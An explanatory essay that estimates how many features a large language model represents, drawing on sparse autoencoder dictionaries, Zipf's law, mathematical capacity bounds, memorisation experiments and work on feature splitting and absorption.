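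But some facts need far fewer exposures, and there is no sharp cut-off. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star with 84% accuracy, although the star and constellation names appeared together only about 21 times on average. The linear edit worked only 44% of the time for this relation, so the model apparently stored much of this knowledge in some other form. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces a model's knowledge back to its training text, found that a 1-billion-parameter model learned some facts it had seen ten times or fewer and forgot some it had seen more than a thousand times.

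The next table gives the number of features for a training set of 20 trillion tokens, again with the most common feature active on every token.

| Exposures needed | Rarest concept learned | s = 0.9 | s = 1.0 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | once in 5 billion tokens | 60 billion | 5 billion | 120 million |
| 1,000 | once in 20 billion tokens | 280 billion | 20 billion | 380 million |
| 100 | once in 200 billion tokens | 3.6 trillion | 200 billion | 2.6 billion |
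| 20 | once in a trillion tokens | 22 trillion | 1 trillion | 10 billion |

Most of the estimates in this table fall within OpenAI's "billions or trillions", which shows how loosely the method constrains the number. In each row, one exposure also means one token on which the feature is active. If a feature is active on ten tokens each time the concept comes up, 1,000 exposures become 10,000 active tokens, and the estimate of 20 billion falls to 2 billion.

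### What models know about obscure things

The calculation also leaves out the size of the model. It would give the same estimate for a small model and a large one trained on the same text, although they don't learn the same number of rare facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) points out that leading models increasingly agree on common facts, so researchers have turned to obscure ones to tell the models apart.

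*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. The results can't be converted into a number of exposures, because Li based the levels on citations, page views and similar measures. But they make Amodei's suggestion of a billion concepts in "even a small model" harder to defend from training data alone.

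Newer models also hold rarer concepts. Li has asked successive models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from multiple years. An estimate of the number of features in a 2024 model would therefore probably be too low for a current one.

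Another possible check is to count the things a model could have features for. Wikidata, a public database of entities linked to Wikipedia, has well over 100 million entries. English Wikipedia has about 7 million articles, and biologists have named roughly 2 million species. The largest Claude dictionary has more live latents than English Wikipedia has articles, yet it lacks latents for many London boroughs. Most of its latents must therefore represent things that don't have their own encyclopedia articles, such as grammatical patterns, code, tone or finer distinctions within familiar topics.

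Catalogues can't set an upper limit on M, because they leave out such features and most of the world's coffee shops. They can't set a lower limit either, because many Wikidata entries are for individual scientific papers that a model may know nothing about. *TailNLG* (2026) notes that a few Wikidata entities have many recorded facts while the vast majority have few, and finds that models were less certain about text on the obscure ones.

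Even if a model with 20 billion features had one for every entry in Wikidata, more than 99% of its features would have to represent something else. In the Anthropic note with the coffee shop example, Chris Olah suggests that some features could represent memorised passages. These could be extremely numerous and almost never active. He thinks very rare features might be the vast majority of all features, and that some may be too rare for researchers to isolate without major advances.

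### Could a model combine common features instead?

All of these estimates assume that a model gives each concept its own direction. But a model might instead identify some concepts by combining features, as in Templeton and colleagues' New York City example, where two broad features together identify the city. If three features are enough to identify an entity, 2,000 features give about 1.3 billion combinations. A layer could then represent a billion concepts with a few thousand features, and the estimates from Zipf's law would then be estimates of the number of concepts, not features.

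The threshold experiment can't rule this out. A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation vector from few latents, so using one latent for New York City instead of two helps it do that, even if the subject model has no separate direction for the city. The more often a combination occurs, the more a latent for it helps. As dictionaries grew, they would add combinations in order of frequency, which would produce much the same relationship between threshold and size. A dictionary could then have a billion interpretable latents even if the model had far fewer features.

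Combinations can be ambiguous, though, when two entities are active at once. Suppose a model represents American cities only by their state and by whether they are the state capital or a large non-capital city. A passage about New York City and Sacramento would activate the features for New York, California, state capital and large non-capital city. A passage about Los Angeles and Albany would activate the same four. If all the features have the same strength, the two activation vectors are identical and don't record which type of city is in which state. A separate direction for each city would solve the problem.

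This makes dedicated features useful for well-known entities, which often appear together, but much less useful for an obscure coffee shop, which seldom shares an activation vector with another obscure coffee shop. The objection is therefore strongest for the rarest concepts, which make up nearly all of the estimated total. The constellation result is consistent with this, since OLMo-7B often answered correctly without the linear structure that Merullo and colleagues found for common relations, but it does not show that the model was combining features.

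### The dictionary's training data

The Claude experiment also has a confound, which Templeton and colleagues acknowledge. They trained the dictionaries on a mixture of text very similar to Claude's training data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If a dictionary has no latent for a rare element, Claude may never have formed a feature for it, or Claude may have one that was active too rarely during the dictionary's training to be learned.

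In September 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a way to tell these explanations apart. They had found few latents specific to biological weapons, even in the 34-million-entry dictionary. They then added synthetic text about biological weapons to a dictionary's training data, without changing Claude. Before they added this text, the most relevant latents covered dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. Afterwards, the dictionary had latents for modifying pathogens and for dispersing viral particles.

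This was a brief, informal report on one topic, and the new latents could be combinations of broader features. But Claude didn't change, so its activation vectors must already have contained the information needed to tell these subjects apart. At least some of the gaps in the dictionaries therefore come from the text researchers use to train them. The one-in-a-billion rule applies only if a concept is about as rare in that text as in Claude's training data.

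## How many features could a network of a given size hold?

Capacity arguments estimate how many features would fit in a network from its size, measured by either the width of a layer or the number of parameters. The answer depends on what the network has to do with a feature. Storing a feature only requires the activation vectors to contain the information. Reading it linearly requires a later layer to recover the feature's strength with a single dot product. Computing it requires some layer to work out from the text that the feature is present. The known limit on how many features a network can compute is far lower than the limit on how many it can store.

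### Nearly perpendicular directions

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, d. Garg and colleagues prove this with a standard argument about coin flips. Two directions are nearly perpendicular if their overlap is close to 0. The overlap is the dot product of two arrows of length 1 in those directions, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 if they point the same way.

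1. To make a direction, flip a coin for each of the d coordinates and set it to +1/√d or −1/√d. The resulting arrow always has length 1.
2. The overlap of two such directions is the average of d random values of +1 or −1. Most of these cancel, so the overlap is typically about 1/√d.
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than some limit μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2).
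4. M directions form fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair breaks the limit is below M²e^(−dμ²/2). As long as this is less than 1, some set of coin flips keeps every pair within the limit. That works for any M up to e^(dμ²/4).

With μ = 0.1, every pair is within six degrees of a right angle.

| Width (d) | Directions with no overlap above 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | at least 28,000 |
| 8,192 | at least 780 million |
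| 16,384 | at least 6 × 10¹⁷ |

Doubling the width squares the number of directions the formula guarantees, but the growth starts slowly. At 768, the width of GPT-2 small, the formula guarantees only 7 directions, which is useless because 768 exactly perpendicular ones are available. At a width of 16,384, a billion directions fit with no overlap above 0.07.

Choosing directions more carefully than by coin flips would hardly reduce the average interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that when M is much larger than d, the average squared interference between features is at least about 1/d for any choice of directions and linear probes. In their tests, random directions came within 0.05% of this minimum.

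Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published weight matrices from trained networks, including the dictionaries of 24 sparse autoencoders, and found between 0.6% and 20% more interference than the minimum. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model came within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what the models learned. If dictionaries are a fair guide to the features, calculations that assume random directions only slightly overestimate how many features fit.

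### How wide must a layer be to read its features?

Even if every pair of directions is nearly perpendicular, a reading picks up interference from all the active features at once, so the required width depends on the number of active features, k, as well as on M. Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for every combination of up to k active features, each with a strength between −1 and 1, to be readable to within a fixed error.

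If the decoder can use any procedure, compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives the width needed. When k of the M features are active, a width of k log(M/k) is enough, up to a constant factor. The decoder finds the set of feature strengths with the smallest total absolute value that would produce the observed activation vector. For suitable directions, including random ones, this recovers the true strengths exactly. The formula is roughly the amount of information needed to specify which k features are active.

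A layer of a network can't easily run such a search on the previous layer's output. In one step, it can take dot products with fixed probe directions, one for each feature. Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log M is enough for accurate readings of this kind, and that at least order (k²/log k) log(M/k) is necessary.

The first half of the proof uses the random directions from above. If every two directions overlap by less than ε/k, where ε is the allowed error, then k active features add an error of less than k × ε/k = ε to any reading. By the coin-flip argument, overlaps this small require a width of order (log M)/(ε/k)², which is of order k² log M for a fixed ε.

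The second half has to rule out cleverer arrangements, including ones in which a feature's probe points in a different direction from the feature itself. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which all the features point in almost the same direction and each probe is almost perpendicular to its own feature, yet every reading is accurate. The proof therefore has to consider how the probes respond to the features, not just how much the features' directions overlap. It uses an M × M table whose entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to feature j alone.

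1. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to detect its own feature. Every entry is a dot product of vectors with d coordinates, so the rank of the table (the number of independent rows) is at most d.
2. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, then every group of M/(4k + 1) features must include a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
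3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, implies that there must then be a great many interfering pairs. There are enough that some probe responds by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of these responses have the same sign. An input that activates exactly those k features shifts the reading by more than ε, even though the probe's own feature is absent.

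Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to features that are either on or off, and to probes followed by a threshold or a ReLU. A sparse autoencoder with a ReLU encoder computes each latent with such a probe, so the same bound applies to it.

The next table gives the value of each formula for a billion features, using natural logarithms and leaving out the constant factors.

| Active count (k) | Any decoder: k log(M/k) | Linear, necessary: (k²/log k) log(M/k) | Linear, sufficient: k² log M |
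|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 355 | 2,400 | 8,300 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 35,000 | 207,000 |

By this rough measure, a layer of width 16,384 could guarantee accurate linear readings of a billion features if 20 are active at a time, but not if 100 are. The total number of features matters much less than the number active at once. Setting k² log M equal to 16,384 gives k = 28 for a billion features and k = 24 for a trillion. A layer that can hold a billion readable features can therefore hold a trillion if slightly fewer are active at once, so we can't use this measure to choose between OpenAI's "billions" and its "trillions".

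The constants in Garg and colleagues' proof are large, though. With an allowed error of 0.5, the proof guarantees that a width of 16,384 can hold a billion readable features only if at most k = 7 are active at once. If the true active count is close to 300, the upper end for the Claude dictionaries, the proof gives no such guarantee at any realistic width.

### Interference on a typical token

A guarantee has to cover the worst possible combination of active features, even if it never occurs in text. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses the average case, with random feature directions in d dimensions and a random choice of k active features. Each active feature of strength 1 moves another feature's reading up or down by about 1/√d. These shifts partly cancel, so the total interference is typically about √(k/d).

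With k = 100 and d = 16,384, the typical error is about 0.08. Active features read close to 1 and inactive ones close to 0, so any particular feature is easy to read. But with M = 1 billion features, there are a billion chances of an unusually large error. The largest is about √(2 log M) ≈ 6.4 times the typical error, or about 0.5.

If the network treats any reading above 0.5 as active, the layer is at its limit. About one activation vector in 13 would have an inactive feature that appears active. In the worst case the readings would be useless, because the 100 features with the largest positive overlap with a given probe would together produce a reading of about 4, even with the probe's own feature absent.

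With 300 active features, the typical interference rises to 0.14, and about 110,000 inactive features would have readings above 0.5. A cut-off of 0.8 would reduce these false readings to about two per vector, but would miss about 21 of the 300 active features.

False readings are a particular problem for the rare features that dominate the estimates based on Zipf's law. A feature for a concept that appears on one token in a billion is of little use if it seems to be active far more often than that. With a cut-off of 0.5 and 100 active features, each inactive feature gives a false reading on about 8 tokens in 100 billion, which is acceptable. With 300 active features, the rate rises to about one token in 9,000, so nearly all of the rare feature's apparent activations would be false.

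These calculations assume that the active features are a random selection and all have the same strength. In real text, some features often occur together, and they would interfere systematically unless training gave them well-separated directions. Shi and colleagues point out that features that rarely occur together can have opposite directions with little interference. A network that used such patterns could hold more features than the calculations suggest. Weak features would be harder to detect than the calculations suggest, since one with a strength of 0.3 would never reach the cut-off.

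### Computing features is much more expensive

Before a layer can store a feature, the network has to compute it. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study a simple version of this task, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. Each output feature should be on only when two particular input features are both on (a logical AND). They prove that computing M features requires at least order M log M parameters, and that a network with layers of d neurons can compute at most order d²/log d features.

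The proof is a counting argument. It starts with one network design that can perform any task of this kind, depending on how its parameters are set.

1. A task specifies which AND goes to which of the M outputs. Even with a fixed set of ANDs, there are M! = M × (M − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and each order is a different task.
2. Anyone who has the parameters can run the network on test inputs and work out which task it performs. The parameters therefore act as a message that identifies one of M! possibilities.
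3. For nearly all the tasks, such a message must be at least about log₂(M!) bits long. This is roughly M log₂ M, or 28 billion bits for a billion features.
4. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs order M log M parameters. A fixed number of layers with d × d weights has order d² parameters, which gives the limit of d²/log d features.

The network may even be wrong on a fixed share of the test inputs, as long as that share is less than half. Adler and Shavit then count only tasks that differ on enough inputs that the errors can't make one look like another, as with the codewords of an error-correcting code.

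For a width d of 16,384, the limit of d²/log d is about 28 million features, although the same width could store at least 6 × 10¹⁷ nearly perpendicular directions. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, or 3.2 billion at this width, which raises the limit to about 170 million new features per layer. A middle layer can still contain billions of features, because the residual stream carries those that many earlier layers computed.

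For a whole model with a trillion parameters, solving M log M = 10¹² gives about 40 billion features, ignoring constants. This is at the lower end of OpenAI's "billions or trillions". By the same formula, a billion features would take about 21 billion parameters. Amodei's "billion or more concepts in even a small model" is possible for a model of that size, but that many would be hard to fit in a model with a few billion parameters.

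Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to a design that must be able to perform every task in a large family. A network for one particular task can be much smaller. Adler and Shavit reply that language models are also general designs, whose parameters determine what they do after training. They suggest extending the proof to language models by showing that training on differently shuffled text produces different functions, but they haven't done this.

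It may also be wrong to count every order of the outputs as a separate task, because any internal direction in a language model can stand for any feature as long as later layers read the right one. If order doesn't matter and the network makes no errors, the number of bits needed per feature hardly changes. Choosing a billion pairs from a billion input features still takes about 29 bits per pair. But if errors are allowed, Adler and Shavit can only prove a bound of order M, which would not clearly rule out hundreds of billions of features in a network with a trillion parameters.

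It is less certain that a network could reach the limit. Adler and Shavit describe an explicit network that comes close, with order √M log M neurons, but it assumes that at most two input features are active. Their extension to k active features multiplies the number of neurons by k × 2ᵏ, which is infeasible for k = 100.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single layer from which a linear probe can read the AND of every pair of input features. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and activates when at least two of them are on. To read a particular AND, a probe averages the neurons connected to both of its inputs. This result is consistent with the bound, even though the layer uses far fewer neurons than d²/log d would seem to allow. The layer always computes the same thing, so its parameters don't have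 to specify which AND to read, and the probes do that instead.

Li and colleagues' results are similar. For a billion features with 100 active, their formulas imply that a reader could obtain all 5 × 10¹⁷ pairwise ANDs from one activation vector with a width of roughly 24,000 to 41,000, depending on how strictly one counts errors and how well one sets the cut-off. But each AND needs its own readout neuron, and they don't count these neurons in the width. No network has 5 × 10¹⁷ neurons, so a real one could compute only some of the ANDs, and selecting which ones uses up parameters. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post about work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reaches the related conclusion that how many small networks fit into a large one depends on their total number of parameters, not their number of neurons.

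### Why quick estimates differ

People who discussed the Claude dictionaries online arrived at much lower figures with short calculations. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter guesses that Claude 3 Sonnet is about as large as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a width of about 8,200. The commenter then squares the width, because the number of things a model can know seems to grow with the square of its width. A second estimate in the discussion divides the number of parameters by the width, and a third divides a guess of 6 billion memorised bits by 12 bits per feature. The table compares these estimates with the result of Adler and Shavit's formula for the same model.

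| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Parameters divided by width (70 billion / 8,192) | 8.5 million |
| Width squared (8,192²) | 67 million |
| Memorised bits divided by bits per feature (6 billion / 12) | 500 million |
| Parameters = M log M | 3.2 billion |

Dividing the parameters by the width assumes that recovering the features takes about as many parameters as the model has. Each dictionary entry is a direction with 8,192 coordinates, so 70 billion numbers are enough for 8.5 million entries. This is a reasonable way to think about the size of a dictionary, but it would limit M only if the model had to use 8,192 of its own parameters for each feature. Adler and Shavit's construction shows that it might not have to, because features share weights and each feature needs on the order of log² M parameters, or a few hundred for billions of features.

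Squaring the width gives the number of weights in one 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. This is close to Adler and Shavit's limit for a single layer, except that their limit also divides by a logarithm, which would reduce the result to about 7 million. A model with 70 billion parameters has about a thousand times as many weights as one such matrix, so the estimate for the whole model is much higher, even after dividing by log M.

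The estimate of 500 million depends mostly on the guess that the model has memorised 6 billion bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit per parameter. Experiments have found that networks can store far more.

### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li also used their experiments with invented biographies to measure how much a model can store. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

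Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so anything a model can predict about them must come from memory. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised this only from 3.5 to 3.8. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels. The figure depends on what the model memorises and how researchers train it.

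Converting bits into features requires knowing how many bits a feature takes. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies provide a yardstick. Each person has a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The date has 67,200 possible values, so it takes 16 bits, and the other four attributes take 7 to 8 bits each. A few more bits for the name bring the total to about 50 bits per person. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store about 40 billion such people if it stored nothing else. At 0.78 bits per parameter it could store 16 billion, and at 3.6 bits, 72 billion.

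This estimate agrees with the 40 billion from Adler and Shavit's bound partly by coincidence. The two are not independent evidence, because both calculations count the bits that parameters can hold. Real models also have to store grammar, reasoning skills and everything else. The calculation also treats a person as a bundle of facts, which might involve several features or have no feature of its own.

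For models that use only some of their parameters on each token (mixture-of-experts models), the total number of parameters matters more than the active number P. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model with the same total, although it used less than 9% of its parameters on each token. In Li's tests of obscure facts, described earlier, total parameters also predicted the knowledge of such models better than active parameters did. Two models that cost the same to run could therefore hold very different numbers of features.

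The information limit applies to features that a model has to memorise one by one, such as those for individual people or coffee shops. A model can have features that follow from a general rule while storing almost no extra information. Hänni and colleagues show that a probe can read the AND of any pair of inputs from suitable untrained networks with random weights. Under a loose enough definition, these networks have an enormous number of features.

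### Do trained models use the room?

Even where these arguments show that a billion features would fit, a trained model may have far fewer, because training may fail to reach such an efficient arrangement or may not favor one.

Small experiments suggest that the number of features a network can hold depends on its training objective. Shi and colleagues describe work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply the same simple function to each of 100 input features. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest, as if it could not share neurons between them. With the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Borobia and colleagues found a similar difference in 400 small networks.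 Training with squared error left 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, while training with the fourth power reduced interference almost exactly to the minimum.

Language models use neither of these losses, so the experiments don't settle whether they pack features densely. Some indirect evidence suggests that they do. Liu and colleagues, in a study that Shi and colleagues summarise, predicted that if a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, its loss should be inversely proportional to its width. In open language models, the loss fell as the width to the power of −0.91, close to the predicted −1. However, the study treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, which gives tens or hundreds of thousands of features rather than billions, and other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

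## Is there a fixed number of features to find?

Every estimate so far has treated M as a definite number, but it could have no single value. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare it to the length of a coastline, which depends on the ruler because a shorter one follows bends that a longer one skips. They ask whether larger dictionaries might keep revealing features at ever finer scales.

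The San Francisco latents show why this is hard to settle. When one latent becomes two and then eleven, Claude may have eleven separate features that the smallest dictionary merged. The larger dictionary would then be closer to the true count. But Claude may instead have one feature for San Francisco, which it combines with features for bridges, parks or prisons. The eleven latents would then be common combinations, and counting them would overstate the number of features. Places in the city may also lie on a continuum, like positions on a map, in which case any number of latents could divide it up and there would be no true count.

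The earthquake latents that Templeton and colleagues found are less ambiguous, since the smallest dictionary had nothing from which they could have split.

### Why a dictionary would split a feature

Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent, which rebuilds everything without explaining any of it. A smaller example shows how the number of latents needed can depend on the error one accepts. Suppose a layer has two features at right angles, which occur together in every possible mixture of strengths. Two latents can rebuild every mixture exactly if both can be active at once. If only one can be active, each latent covers only the mixtures near its own direction, so the dictionary must divide the quarter circle between the two features into slices.

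| Latents, with one active at a time | Largest error, as a share of the vector's squared length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.006% |

No finite number of slices brings the error to zero. Someone who wanted an error below 1% would need eight latents and might report eight features, although there are only two.

Real dictionaries allow dozens or hundreds of active latents, but using one latent for a combination instead of two still reduces the number active, as with New York City. If a model has one feature for pets and another for dogs, a dictionary can use a single latent for the sum of the two directions. The general pet latent can then stay inactive whenever the pet is a dog, which researchers call absorption.

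Shi and colleagues describe an example that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One latent responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", which had its own latent. Switching off the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the wrong ones, by more than 6 points. Switching off any other latent changed the score by no more than 0.5. Removing the direction for "begins with S" from the "short" latent eliminated the effect. The "short" latent therefore partly represented the S feature, so a count of latents would include that feature more than once.

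Splitting can lower the training loss even when the true features have no finer parts. In another study that Shi and colleagues cover, Makelov and colleagues generated artificial data from two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were two underlying features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss, counting both error and sparsity penalty, than the best possible dictionary with two latents. This result holds even with unlimited data.

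Besides splitting a smaller dictionary's latents, a larger dictionary can capture information the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one, and adding all those with no close counterpart lowered the reconstruction error by about 10%. They then trained a dictionary of only 2,304 entries on the directions of a 49,152-entry dictionary, treating each direction as if it were an activation vector. With about four entries active at a time, it accounted for 55% of the variance in those directions. Many of the 49,152 latents therefore seem to be partly combinations of a few thousand common elements. But much of the variance remained unexplained, and the test examined only the directions, not whether the model uses these common elements.

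### Features that are curves

Continuous features can also lead a dictionary to add latents. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some language models represent days of the week and months of the year as points around a circle, and a count of characters as a position along a curve. Researchers call such a feature a manifold. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it. One could count the days of the week as one feature, as two dimensions or as seven features, and the model's behaviour might not support one count over the others.

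Michaud and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. As they added latents, each one covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. They worried that dictionaries for real models might use up latents this way on common curved features and never learn rare features. Their model treats a dictionary as n latents to divide among features.

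1. The frequency of features falls with their rank to the power 1 + α. This is the exponent s from the discussion of Zipf's law, so s = 1 means α = 0.
2. A feature with m latents contributes an error of m^(−β) whenever it is active. A simple on/off feature needs only one latent, after which more are useless. For a curve with a small β, the error falls slowly and every extra latent helps a little.
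3. The best division continues until one more latent would reduce the total error equally wherever it went. The number of latents for the feature of rank i is then proportional to i to the power −(1 + α)/(1 + β).
4. If β is larger than α, most latents go to the long tail of rarer features, and the number of features found grows in proportion to n.
5. If β is smaller than α, a few very common features take a fixed share of the latents, however large the dictionary. The number of features found then grows only as n to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α).

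With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a dictionary 100 times larger would find only about 40 times as many features. Even a single curve can take up most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a curve, and its β was far below α. A dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the curve.

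Michaud and colleagues could not say whether real dictionaries behave like this, because nobody knows α or β. If frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, α is 0 and the distortion cannot occur. The measured frequencies of latents fall even more slowly than that, but this doesn't rule out the distortion, because splitting itself flattens the measured curve. The GPT-4 scaling law doesn't settle the question either. In their model, the reducible error falls as n^(−α) when added latents represent new features and as n^(−β) when they go to features already represented, so the observed exponent could be either α or β.

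The evidence is mixed. When Michaud and colleagues used artificial features that varied in strength as well as in position, the loss levelled off early and the autoencoders stopped subdividing the features. The researchers think real features may vary in the same way. But Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary trained by Braun and colleagues used 593 latents for a single high-variance direction, even though changing that direction had no effect on the model's output beyond the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activation vectors used two latents for the same direction.

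### Would random directions do as well?

If a dictionary's directions came from the subject model, replacing them with random ones should ruin the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in 2026 with partly random dictionaries. In some they froze the decoder at its random starting values, in others they froze the encoder, and in others they let each decoder direction move only slightly from its starting value. They trained everything else without restriction on real activation vectors. Shi and colleagues report the results.

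| Test | Partly random dictionaries | Fully trained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model predict from a description when a latent activates? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Can a single latent identify a given concept? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Can editing latents change the model's output as intended? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random dictionaries could still learn a lot. With a frozen decoder, for instance, the encoder can learn when each latent should activate, which is all the first two tests measure. The difference was larger in harder tests. When researchers could use five latents to identify a concept, the trained dictionaries' lead grew to between 3% and 8% of their score. A frozen random decoder also did much worse in a test by Makelov and colleagues, in which a few edits to latents had to control how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

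Training does find better directions, but the usual scores barely reflect the improvement. A dictionary with a million latents that people can describe is therefore not evidence of a million features, because a dictionary with mostly random directions can have nearly as many describable latents.

Changing only the random starting values also changes a dictionary. Two dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained this way shared 42% of their latents. Small dictionaries agree much better. Leask and colleagues trained two with 3,072 latents each, and 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other, although several could match the same latent. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study of 96 dictionaries, the latents that kept reappearing carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms of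 text.

Counting only the stable latents would therefore give a more reproducible number, but it would leave out most of the features that the larger estimates include. If nearly all features are rare, as Zipf's law implies, then most of them are among the latents that are hardest to distinguish from accidents of training.

### Error that more latents would not remove

Olah's note called the features that dictionaries had not yet found the "dark matter" of neural networks. Researchers now use the term differently, for everything that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues measured how this reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, using public dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Their fit, as quoted by Shi and colleagues, puts the share of variance that a dictionary of n entries leaves unexplained at 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317).

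| Dictionary size (n) | Unexplained variance | Part due to the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 60% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% | 85% |
| 1 billion | 19% | 98% |

If the fit holds that far, a million-entry dictionary leaves 22% of the variance unexplained, and making it larger could recover only about 3 percentage points. The remaining 19 or so would have to be caused by something other than too few latents. A penalty on activation makes latents respond too weakly even when their directions are right. The layer may also contain information spread across many dimensions on every token, which a sum of a few directions can't reproduce.

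Another possible explanation is unstructured noise in the layer, which would leave an error that hardly falls as n grows. When Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on random vectors with no structure, doubling the number of entries lowered the error by about 3%, compared with about 16% for the activation vectors of GPT-2 small. Error can therefore fall a little even when there are no features to find.

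Engels and colleagues tried to separate the sources of the error. They found that a linear function of the activation vector could predict between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's size. Large dictionaries also tended to fail on the same passages as small ones. When the number of active features was held fixed, the part of the error that a linear function could predict shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed about the same. The shrinking part is more likely to reflect missing features, although Shi and colleagues caution that predictable structure need not consist of interpretable features.

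Even so, hundreds of millions of features could be missing, because very rare ones add so little to the average error that they would fit into the 3 percentage points.

### The case for a fixed list

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) gives the strongest argument that M is a definite number. It is by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who also proved the limits on linear readings. They assume that a true list of features exists, so that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K of M feature directions. They also assume that the directions are spread out enough for the active features to be recovered, and that every combination of K features occurs at a rich variety of strengths. They then ask whether a different dictionary could describe the same vectors equally well.

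They prove that it could not. Any finite dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly must sometimes use at least K active entries. If it has fewer than M entries, it must sometimes use at least 2K, and if it has the same M and K, it must be the true list. Under these assumptions, M is the size of the smallest exact dictionary that always uses fewer than 2K active entries. Gao and colleagues' degenerate dictionary is not a counterexample, because it needs infinitely many entries to be exact.

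The researchers give the example of a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own. That takes two words, the new one and another that means "without the sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

A related theorem gives a lower bound on the number of active entries needed when features are merged. For almost any choice of M directions in d dimensions, an exact dictionary with M′ entries, where d < M′ < M, must sometimes use at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M active entries. In a layer of width 4,096, a dictionary with 10% fewer entries than directions would sometimes need at least 411 active entries, whether M is a million or a billion.

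Real dictionaries are never exact and are probably far too small, so for them the researchers rely on the earlier theorem that growing dictionaries recover more and more of the most common features. The theorem assumes that the dictionary has the right active count, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that any two features sometimes occur apart. It guarantees recovery of every feature that is common enough compared with all the features beyond rank n combined.

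This guarantee is weak for the frequencies that matter here. In the earlier example, with a billion features and 20 active at a time, about four of the features active per token are outside the 12 million most common. A single feature can be active at most once per token, so unless the theorem's constant is well below 1, it doesn't guarantee that a dictionary of 12 million entries would recover even the most common feature. The researchers hope for a stronger version.

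The experiments on embedding models are more persuasive. The researchers used about 90 million texts and two models, Google's Gemini and the Llama-based Nemotron. They paired latents whose directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. For comparison, they retrained some of the Gemini dictionaries at the same size from a different random start.

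| Dictionary size | Persistent latents, Gemini | Persistent latents, Nemotron | Matched after retraining at the same size, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) | 92% |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) | 87% |
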